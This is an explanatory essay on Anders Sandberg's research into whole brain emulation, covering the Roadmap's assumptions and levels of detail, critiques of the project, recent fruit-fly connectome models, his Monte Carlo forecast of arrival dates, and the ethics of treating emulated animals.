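# Anders Sandberg's research on whole brain emulation in the Oxford Martin programme years

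## What is whole brain emulation, and what must be true for it to work?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. The running copy is called an emulation. Science-fiction writers usually call the process "uploading". Nobody has done it yet, even for a fruit fly. A working emulation of a human brain would be a human-level intelligence that nobody had to design, and anyone with its file and enough computers could run more copies.

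Anders Sandberg took a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Stockholm University and then, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's profile of him, became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University group that studied humanity's long-term future. In May 2007 FHI held a two-day workshop on emulation for neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computing experts. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, usually known as the Roadmap, set out the technologies that emulation would need, the assumptions behind it and the main uncertainties. Sandberg's co-author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was FHI's founding director and also directed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which studied where powerful technologies were heading and how to prepare for them. The Oxford Martin School, which funds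 interdisciplinary research at the university, announced the programme in *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010), naming Bostrom as director alongside the computer scientist Bill Roscoe and FHI as a main source of expertise. According to the School's page on *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the programme started in 2011 and the School's grant ended in 2015. Sandberg (2024), in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts the programme among FHI's own projects.

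The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing what the other's processor and memory do at each step. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outputs. They define both terms for a system whose internal state x changes under inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A brain emulation probably can't meet this strict definition, because the brain's dynamics are likely to be chaotic and tiny differences between two copies would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only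 that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Emulating a brain takes scanning, interpretation and simulation. A laboratory preserves the brain chemically, cuts it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and images each piece without losing track of the cells that cross a cut. Software then traces every neuron through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), identifies cell types and estimates the numbers the model needs, producing a database of parts. A computer then runs equations for all the parts together and connects them to a simulated body, and possibly a simulated environment, so that the brain has something to sense and something to move.

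### Copying without understanding

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, a chapter in a volume on the philosophy of AI, presented emulation as a way to create intelligence in software by copying biological intelligence, without necessarily understanding it. The chapter's standard was "full functional equivalence", meaning that the copy must reproduce all the original's relevant behaviour and its internal causal links. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a critique of the project, identifies the assumption on which most of the argument rests. This assumption, which Sandberg called "nonorganicism", is that one must understand the brain's component parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. Sandberg also thought that the philosophy of mind had produced no conclusive argument against emulation.

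The Roadmap claims that researchers could emulate a brain without being able to explain its high-level behaviour, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read if he can tell the letters apart. Given a complete database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, the high-level behaviour should follow. For instance, if rhythmic firing across the brain turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that researchers still need some functional understanding to know which data to collect, and some understanding of high-level behaviour to tell whether the emulation works.

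Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, accepts that minds arise from physical machinery but doubts that they arise from the bottom up in the way whole brain emulation requires. Following Todd Feinberg, a theorist of consciousness, Shores considers the possibility that no layer of the brain stands above the others. On this view, recognising one's grandmother takes all the layers at once. If each part of the brain depends on what the others are doing, programmers may need to understand the high levels before they can program the low ones.

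I don't think mutual dependence is enough to support the objection. Shores's own example of the emulator's method is a swarm of gnats. If you model how one gnat reacts to others and run thousands of them, the swarm's coordinated motion should appear. Every gnat depends on the rest, yet the modeller doesn't need a theory of swarms. The objection would have force if the way a neuron responds changed with the state of the whole brain, in ways that studying that neuron's wiring could not reveal. Something close to this does happen, and Mandelbaum's criticism is based on it.

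### Digital copies of noisy brains

Emulation also requires brain activity to be computable. The Roadmap relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised digital computer) can compute any function that a physical process computes. If the thesis is right and brain activity is such a function, some program can do what a brain does. A separate assumption is that people could build a computer that runs the program at a useful speed.

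Shores objects that digital values have gaps between them, while much in the brain varies continuously, including the interval between a neuron's pulses and the strengths of connections that change during learning. Sandberg and Bostrom had already argued that every physical quantity fluctuates slightly, so once the digital steps are smaller than these fluctuations, the digital version is as accurate as the continuous one. Shores replies that the noise itself can be useful, citing research by A. F. Murray in which analogue noise helped neural networks adapt more than digital noise did. He proposes that brains need the unlimited range of values between digital steps. He adds that neural noise may be "wild" in the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's sense, with extreme events far more common than a bell curve predicts and each disturbance having lasting, unpredictable effects. An emulation subject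 to such noise could become very different from the person copied.

Murray's result is a reason to put noise into an emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom already proposed to do with pseudo-random numbers. It is a weaker reason to think the noise must be continuous, since the jitter would mask any difference finer than itself. Wild noise is harder to imitate than coin-tossing, but programs can generate random sequences with heavy tails and long memory, and physical limits on a real neuron's voltage keep its swings bounded. I would concede the drift. It is compatible with the softer definition of emulation, because the original person would also drift if she could live the same week twice, but it matters to anyone who hopes that the emulation will *be* the original person. That hope belongs to the most ambitious of the Roadmap's success criteria, and Sandberg and Bostrom chose not to examine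 it.

### How much detail?

The assumption most likely to decide whether emulation works is scale separation, which means that a system's behaviour at one level of detail can be predicted without modelling the finer levels below it. Sandberg and Bostrom give the laser as an example. Atoms interact with light in complicated ways, yet a model that tracks only the large-scale patterns of light predicts the beam accurately. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep altering the large ones, so a modeller has to include everything. The Roadmap says that emulation fails if the brain is like the turbulent fluid at every scale a computer could handle. Electrical stimulation of individual neurons can influence an animal's decisions about what it senses, which is some cause for worry because it shows that very small events sometimes affect behaviour.

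Nobody knew in 2008 where a cut-off might lie, so the Roadmap used a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the level above it and adds more.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
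| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | The location of those complexes within the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
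| 11 | Quantum interactions |

More detailed models need less theory but more computing power. A model of molecules would rely on basic mechanics, which is well understood, but would need an enormous computer. A model of brain regions would need little computing power, but nobody knows what the regions compute. The estimates of which level emulation requires were informed guesses. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, with scans that resolve about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that a coarser model would do, and two others suspected that the first emulations would have to go down to level 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that capturing everything its chemistry computes would more likely require level 6 or a more detailed one.

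### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mandelbaum thinks the guesses hide a serious problem. In his view, emulation is attractive because scientists know how to make a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. But an anatomical wiring diagram omits the electrical connections between neurons, hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose connectome dates from 1986, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can bring on sleep or excitement, probably without altering the connectome.

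He argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who believes that a mind depends on functional organisation and could therefore run on different hardware. One option is to accept that consciousness depends on the particular biology of brains, in which case software cannot have it. The other is to become a "subneural functionalist", who believes that the properties that matter lie below the level of the neuron. This view still allows a mind to run on different hardware in principle, but it makes emulation far harder because there is much more to know and upload at a finer level. If the brain has to be copied molecule by molecule, he considers emulation unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

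The best reply to Mandelbaum is that Sandberg and Bostrom were subneural functionalists from the start. Their ladder places modulation at level 5 and neurotransmitter concentrations at level 6, both within the range that the workshop thought necessary. Mandelbaum's evidence refutes the claim that a connectome alone is enough, but the Roadmap does not make that claim. He also conflates having data about the brain with understanding how the whole brain works. Emulation at a finer level requires more data but, if the ladder is right, less understanding, and only the understanding required bears on nonorganicism.

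Part of the objection still holds. A microscope image of preserved tissue shows the shapes of cells, but the project also needs to know how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to each modulator. Researchers would have to infer those properties from shape, cell type or chemical labels added before the scan. Whether they can is an empirical question, and Mandelbaum is right that it would remain open even if they mapped the connections successfully.

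He also argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings might have no desires, and without desires they would do nothing. The Roadmap's behavioural criteria make this testable, because an emulation that did nothing would fail them, while one that pursued its original's goals would pass whether or not it had feelings.

### What the flies can do

The fruit fly is now the best animal for studying how much a connectome can explain. In September 2026, researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, Google and partner institutions published a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, count 166,691 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report 125 million connections and call it the largest brain map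 to date by number of neurons. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so a modeller can follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that drive the legs. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling it as still out of reach.

A connectome, or map of the connections between neurons, can be turned into a working model only by adding information the map lacks. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the simplest method. The connectome becomes a table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a positive sign if the connection excites and a negative sign if it inhibits. The table doesn't show how much current each synapse passes, how long it delays a signal or what electrical properties each neuron has. Philip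 Shiu and colleagues dealt with these gaps in a 2024 model by simplifying heavily. Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. All neurons have identical settings, and the strength of each connection is A_ij times a single constant, which the team found by trial and error.

This crude model reproduces parts of the fly's circuits for feeding and grooming. For example, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produces activity in the neurons that extend the mouthparts. This is encouraging for scale separation because it shows that a model can reproduce some reactions while leaving out nearly all the chemistry. But these reactions are short and stereotyped, and the fly is a favorable case for the method. As Mineault points out, wiring is much the same from fly to fly and drives much of what the brain does, whereas in the mammalian cortex much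 depends on learning.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, put the Shiu model into a virtual body. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross first described the result as a complete brain emulation, with more than 125,000 neurons, that produced several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a more modest claim and puts the brain model at about 140,000 neurons. Every 15 milliseconds the program converts what the virtual fly touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and reads a handful of output neurons. Two of them control turning, another forward speed, and another feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate the walking of real flies, turn these signals into leg movements.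 Visual signals also enter the brain model, but Eon describes them as somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does.

The brain model partly determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but the fly's ability to walk comes from elsewhere. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and they used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Eon's experience suggests that the body is a substantial problem of its own, although Mandelbaum had considered it a small obstacle for anyone who could already copy a brain.

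The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* gives an outside assessment of Eon's simulated fly. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulation of the roundworm's roughly 300-neuron nervous system to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network by trial and error to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the hybrid walked. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected to the fly body this way might produce a walking fly. The article reports that Eon also used trial-and-error training to join its parts, but Eon's own account describes hand-set links and imitation-trained controllers, so the comparison may be inexact. A fly that walks on a screen is very weak evidence that its brain model is right, though this does not mean that the wiring in Eon's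 fly does nothing. A better test would be to scramble the connections, leave everything else alone and see which behaviours disappear, but Eon's account reports no such test. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The release of the male fly connectome led to a wave of amateur demonstrations in which fly brains apparently played Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of them lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player, by its maker's account, had overlearned a single track and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it could do the task, which made the fly's actual wiring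 irrelevant.

Even a perfect version of the Shiu model would not meet Sandberg's definition, because its connections are fixed. In a living brain, synapse strengths are part of the state x, and the rule f changes them in response to experience. A model that keeps them fixed follows a different rule. Its outputs may match the animal's for a few seconds, which makes it a simulation over that period, but they will diverge as the animal learns. Eon Systems says that learning, hormonal change and internal state are largely missing from its fly, and notes that real flies respond differently to the same input when hungry and when full.

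Under the Roadmap's success criteria, a model with fixed connections might qualify as a "functional brain emulation", which only has to show basic activity typical of the species, such as a recognisable waking or sleeping state. It would fall short of the higher criteria. The next one requires the species' full range of behaviour and full capacity to learn, and the one after that requires most of the particular brain's memories and skills, enough that someone who knew the animal could recognise it.

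To add learning, modellers need to know how each kind of synapse changes, which a connectome doesn't show because it records only one moment in one animal's life. Researchers are starting to collect some of the missing data. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that combined a connectome of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to model how the circuit learns to predict sensations. Their team has also released a preliminary dataset that covers both the neural activity and the wiring of a single larval zebrafish. With such data, researchers can build a model from the wiring alone and check its predictions against the activity recorded in the same brain.

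## When did Sandberg's model expect emulation to arrive?

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so in the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a separate date for each level of detail. They estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts in a human brain by the operations each part needs per update and the number of updates per second. They then extended past trends in computing prices to find the year when a million dollars would buy that much power. Power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

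| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year affordable for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Year affordable for $1 million, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: firing neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7: proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8: protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
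| 9: location of complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

A billion-dollar budget brings these dates forward by 11 years on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one. The level 4 entry looks too low, because the Roadmap's own inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second give 10^19 operations a second. The Roadmap estimates that a tenfold increase in required computing power delays the date by about five years. Even for levels 4 to 6, which the 2007 workshop favoured, the dates run from 2019 to 2087, and they cover only the hardware.

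In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg tried to turn this spread into a probability distribution that also accounted for scanning and neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model is run many times with randomly drawn values for its uncertain inputs, which produces a distribution of results. He ran 100,000 scenarios.

### How a scenario works

Each scenario starts with a level of detail, drawn from around level 5 with a variance of one level. This level determines how much computing power an emulation needs to run at the speed of a living brain.

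The model then draws a budget for computers, between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg made the logarithm of the budget uniform, so a project is as likely to have between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Half the simulated projects therefore have less than about $32 million.

Sandberg then projected how computing power per dollar would grow. He picked points at random from historical data, allowing repeats, until he had as many as in the original set. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to them, which climbs exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Each resampling gives a different curve. The hardware is ready in the year when computing power per dollar, multiplied by the budget, reaches what the emulation needs, which never happens if the ceiling is too low.

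Scanning and neuroscience depend on a separate starting date, when research moves from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Sandberg assumed this would happen at some point in the following 30 years. After that, scanning takes a random time with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10 years, by analogy with the effort to sequence the human genome. He flipped any negative draws to positive. The time for neuroscience, meaning learning to turn a scan into a running model, varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

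In this illustrative scenario, every number is invented except the Roadmap's computing requirement. The model draws level 5, which needs 10^22 operations per second. With a budget of $100 million, each dollar has to buy 10^14 operations per second, which the computing curve reaches in 2058. Industrial scanning research starts in 2026 and takes 11 years, so scanning is ready in 2037. Neuroscience takes 25 years and is ready in 2051. Emulation arrives in 2058 because hardware is the limiting technology, meaning the last to be ready.

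If neuroscience takes 55 years, emulation arrives in 2081 instead of 2058, and computers have 23 more years to get cheaper. A hundred-thousandfold fall in prices over that time would cut the cost of an emulation's hardware from $100 million to $1,000.

### What the dates mean

The first two versions of the paper used computing data from the economist William Nordhaus. Version 1.2 switched to a dataset by Koh and Magee, kept the Nordhaus results in an appendix, and added an exponential curve with no ceiling.

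| Computing curve | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Scenarios that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, since the curve has no ceiling |

The quartiles and medians count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In the first row that is 80% of them, so the median of 2064 means a 40% chance of emulation by that year, not 50%. The overall probability passes 50% sometime before 2080, when it reaches 60%. With the Nordhaus data, it is about 25% by 2059 and never rises above 49%.

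This also explains why the Nordhaus data give an earlier median even though they imply less computing power in the long run. Low ceilings eliminate the scenarios that need the most computing power. Emulation would have arrived late in those scenarios, so removing them makes the median earlier.

Even the 40% figure holds only if emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg left out the possibility that brains aren't computable or that no scan can capture the relevant data, because he thought nobody could estimate its probability. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that emulation is possible, the figure falls to 20%.

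The ceilings are also very poorly constrained. In the median scenario for 2100, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS (million instructions per second) with the Koh and Magee data, about a trillion times the 6.4 × 10^8 of a similar unit that it buys with the Nordhaus data. The top 5% of the Koh and Magee scenarios exceed 3 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so in those scenarios a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer working at that limit.

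The units may also be wrong. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he calls roughly the level of proteins. The Roadmap's figure for proteins is 10^26 operations per second, or 10^20 MIPS. If only the label is wrong, the results are unaffected. If the simulation itself mixed the units, it required a million times too much computing power, and at the Roadmap's rates of progress the hardware dates would be 22 to 38 years too late.

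### Hanson's objection to the ceiling

The economist Robin Hanson had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, but he objected to its limit on computing power per dollar, which means the cost of computing can never fall below a fixed level. In the version he was responding to, which used Nordhaus's data, costs come close to that level by about 2040. Hanson found it plausible that costs would fall more slowly, but not that they would soon stop falling permanently at a level far above the cost of a biological brain, which hardly looks optimised. He also objected to the fixed range of project budgets, because budgets that never grow imply that economic growth has stopped too.

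One commenter replied that the comparison with biology is misleading because a brain just runs, whereas an emulation has to calculate what the brain's parts would do. That could remain more expensive however good computers become. This is a fair reason to doubt that emulations must eventually be cheaper than brains, but not a reason to expect computing costs to stop falling around 2040.

Sandberg answered in the same discussion that he had tried joining several exponential curves together. But a curve allowed to bend at some future date can bend in any direction and still fit the past data equally well. The best he could do was assume that the latest growth rate would last forever, which he found unsatisfactory. He also suggested asking experts where the ceiling might be, as the workshop had done for the level of detail.

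In Appendix B of version 1.2, Sandberg accepted that the S-curve's minimum cost per operation was a pessimistic assumption, since a rich enough civilisation might afford vast computing resources anyway. When he removed this limit, the median arrival date moved from 2064 to 2115.

The S-curve is above the pure exponential during the decades in which most scenarios succeed. An exponential has only one growth rate, so fitting it to the whole historical record averages the slow early decades with the faster recent ones. It therefore grows more slowly than computing has lately, whereas an S-curve can follow the recent acceleration and then flatten out.

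Appendix B doesn't really test Hanson's view, because its exponential slows progress immediately and its budgets stay capped. Hanson thought progress might slow but not stop. A better test would start from the recent growth rate, let it decline gradually, and let budgets grow with the economy. Sandberg did say that, in general, faster growth would make hardware ready sooner, so the arrival date would depend more on scanning and neuroscience and be more uncertain.

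### Which technology comes last

With the Koh and Magee data, hardware is the limiting technology in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg cared about this because it affects how much warning society would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and it will be clear that human emulation only requires cheaper computers. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could be sudden, perhaps after decades of such slow progress that people have stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for a large number of emulations.

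These shares depend heavily on the computing data. With the Nordhaus data, neuroscience comes last in 51% of scenarios and hardware in 32%, but hardware is nearly always last with the pure exponential.

The limiting technology also determines the overshoot, which is the number of emulations that a million dollars of computing could run when emulation first works. Sandberg chose a million dollars because an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at about that price. When hardware is the last technology to arrive, the first emulation uses a project's whole budget, so the overshoot must be between 0.001 (for a billion-dollar project) and 1 (for a million-dollar project).

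When scanning or neuroscience comes last, there may be a hardware overhang, with enough computing power available before the software that can use it. The overshoot in computing power is less than 1,000-fold in the densest part of the distribution, but it reaches several billion-fold in the top quarter of these scenarios and 10^16-fold in the top tenth. Emulations might outnumber people almost as soon as they exist, or a smaller number might run much faster than human brains. The most extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them. They also rely on the highest limits on computing power, the least believable part of the model.

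Version 1.2 added an estimate of energy use, based on the historical trend in computing efficiency. Most of the first emulations would use far more power than a biological brain, and some would need more than the world's electricity production at the time of writing. Emulations that came late because neuroscience had held them back could use very little. After 2050, many of the efficiency curves approach or pass the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases a bit. To pass this limit, computers would need to avoid erasing information. Cooling them from room temperature to 3 kelvin would lower the limit only by a factor of 100, before counting the energy spent on cooling. The model leaves out the cost of energy and draws efficiency independently of computing power, although the two would probably improve together.

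### How much to trust the forecast

Sandberg wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. Running 100,000 scenarios shows precisely what those guesses imply, but it adds no evidence for them. The model is transparent, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the predictions change.

The date was not unusual for its time. Eth, Foust and Whale considered four scenarios in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013) and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists by 2063. That is almost exactly Sandberg's median, but both dates are educated guesses from the same period, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

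Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, pointed out that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it requires, and that the others may contain bottlenecks. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met, so adding another requirement can only delay the predicted date or leave it unchanged.

### The inputs in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), published 17 years after the Roadmap, still calls the hardware requirements radically uncertain because nobody has established how much detail an emulation needs. It uses two models as reference points: one with very simple firing neurons, and one that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and includes short-term changes in synapse strength.

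*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that builds on their work, gives a figure of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second for the more detailed model of a human brain. That is about 700 times less than the Roadmap's figure for level 5, mainly because the Roadmap assumed 10^15 compartments, while this model has five for each of 86 billion neurons, or about 4 × 10^11. But this model omits neuromodulation and long-term learning, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments.

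Processing speed may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Sandberg left out storage because he expected there to be enough of it many years before there was enough processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains are memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and connection speed 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years for processing speed, 10 for memory bandwidth and 14 for connection speed.

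A 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University shows the effect. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), they simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. It was far from an emulation of any person's brain, since the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few.

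Scanning has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 in the original roundworm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require a further 10,000-fold drop, to about one cent per neuron. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace. Schons estimates that checking the tracing alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, although a Google tool called PATHFINDER reduces the human work about eightyfold. Sandberg's ten-year average for scanning may prove reasonable once an industrial effort begins, but none has begun for the human brain, so his scenarios with a start before now are already out of date.

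The largest change concerns neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, concludes that the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Researchers have not yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at single-cell resolution. The best recordings of the roundworm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, partly because the worm's head moves too much to track. Whole-brain recordings at that resolution are not expected for mammals, so modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues cite some evidence that this can work, from a study of mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength, but no general method exists yet.

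This makes what Sandberg called a neuroscience-limited scenario more likely. It was also the input he trusted least. He thought researchers would learn what kind of problem scan interpretation was too late for comparisons with similar past projects to help a forecast.

Data are the main barrier, but a hardware overhang doesn't necessarily exist yet. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (an AI chip introduced in 2022) or their equivalent, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A million dollars would run it for about half a day to two days. An overhang on the scale of Sandberg's extreme scenarios would need many more years of falling prices while neuroscience lagged behind.

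### Schons's timeline and the price of a project

Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a good emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also estimates a few decades, but the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, so the forecasts are not independent.

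Schons's range, from the late 2040s to around 2100, contains the middle half of Sandberg's main distribution. The agreement is weaker than it looks because Sandberg's model is about copying one particular brain, while Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people and have no individual's memories or personality. An emulation of a specific person would presumably come later.

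They also differ about money. Sandberg's cap of a billion dollars for computing was generous in 2014 but is modest for a current AI project. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. At about $2 an hour per H100, the rate implied by the costs above, a year's use of 100,000 of them, the original size of xAI's Colossus data centre, would cost about $1.75 billion. Raising the cap would change the forecast only modestly, since on the Roadmap's price trends, ten times the budget brings the hardware date forward by four to six years.

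Sandberg set no budget for scanning, which is a more serious omission. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. That is more than the tens of billions he allows for the entire emulation, so his own optimistic timeline depends on scanning becoming much cheaper.

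## How should emulated animals and people be treated?

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, because animal brains are smaller and easier to obtain. Laboratories will therefore have to decide how to treat a simulated mouse before anyone knows whether it can suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) called the moral status of such animals uncertain and proposed a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat them. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalled switching off his office computer one evening and realising that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

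A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what makes an animal a moral patient. Jeremy Bentham thought it was the capacity to suffer, while others think it is having desires and goals. Immanuel Kant denied that animals matter in themselves, but he still thought kicking a dog was wrong because it is cruel. Sandberg was agnostic about whether a moral patient must have experiences, so proof that an emulation felt nothing would not completely settle for him whether it was one. He noted that some environmental ethicists extend partial rights to species and natural environments.

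### The principle of analogy

The principle, as BioEdge quotes it, is to assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as ..." and to "treat it correspondingly". Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes another passage, in which Sandberg adds that the rule holds "absent countervailing evidence". Under this rule, a simulated mouse is treated like a real one because it might feel pain, and anyone who wants to treat it worse has to produce the countervailing evidence.

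Sandberg's example is pinching a mouse's tail. In a living mouse, the pinch activates pain-sensing neurons, the signal reaches the brain, and the mouse squeals and pulls away. In an emulation, the program activates the corresponding neurons, the modelled brain passes through the corresponding states, and the simulated body pulls away. According to Live Science, the paper says that if pinching the living mouse is cruel, the same cruel impulse lies behind pinching the emulated one. That is close to Kant's reasoning and would apply even if the emulation felt nothing, while the principle adds a reason that concerns the mouse itself.

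Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, offer a more general argument for the same conclusion. If two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Being made of software doesn't obviously qualify. But someone who thinks consciousness depends on the particular biology of brains, as Mandelbaum thought it might, can point to a relevant difference. The principle of analogy offers a way to act while the question remains open, but it doesn't refute that view.

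The argument for caution is that treating an unfeeling program kindly wastes some effort, while treating a feeling one carelessly causes real suffering, perhaps in thousands of copies. However, if a simulated mouse gets exactly the same protection as a living one, researchers have less reason to switch to emulations, and the living mouse almost certainly can suffer. If there is a 10% chance that the emulation can suffer too, replacing one living mouse with one emulation cuts the expected number of suffering mice from 1 to 0.1. Running 1,000 copies raises it to 100. The principle is a sensible rule for handling emulations, but it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to prefer experiments on living animals.

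Sandberg gave Ars Technica two examples of countervailing evidence. If the emulation's electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, the model would be too inaccurate to worry about. If it looked like an epileptic seizure, the emulation probably wouldn't be conscious either, although by then the model would be close enough to the animal to be worrisome. He also feared that researchers would dismiss the question because raising it would complicate planning meetings, and that once people had decided that simulations don't matter, they would have a motive to keep believing it.

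### Simulated animals in the laboratory

Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. Real painkillers have side effects on the body, but in an emulation a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would prevent any suffering, and would do little harm if the emulations could not suffer.

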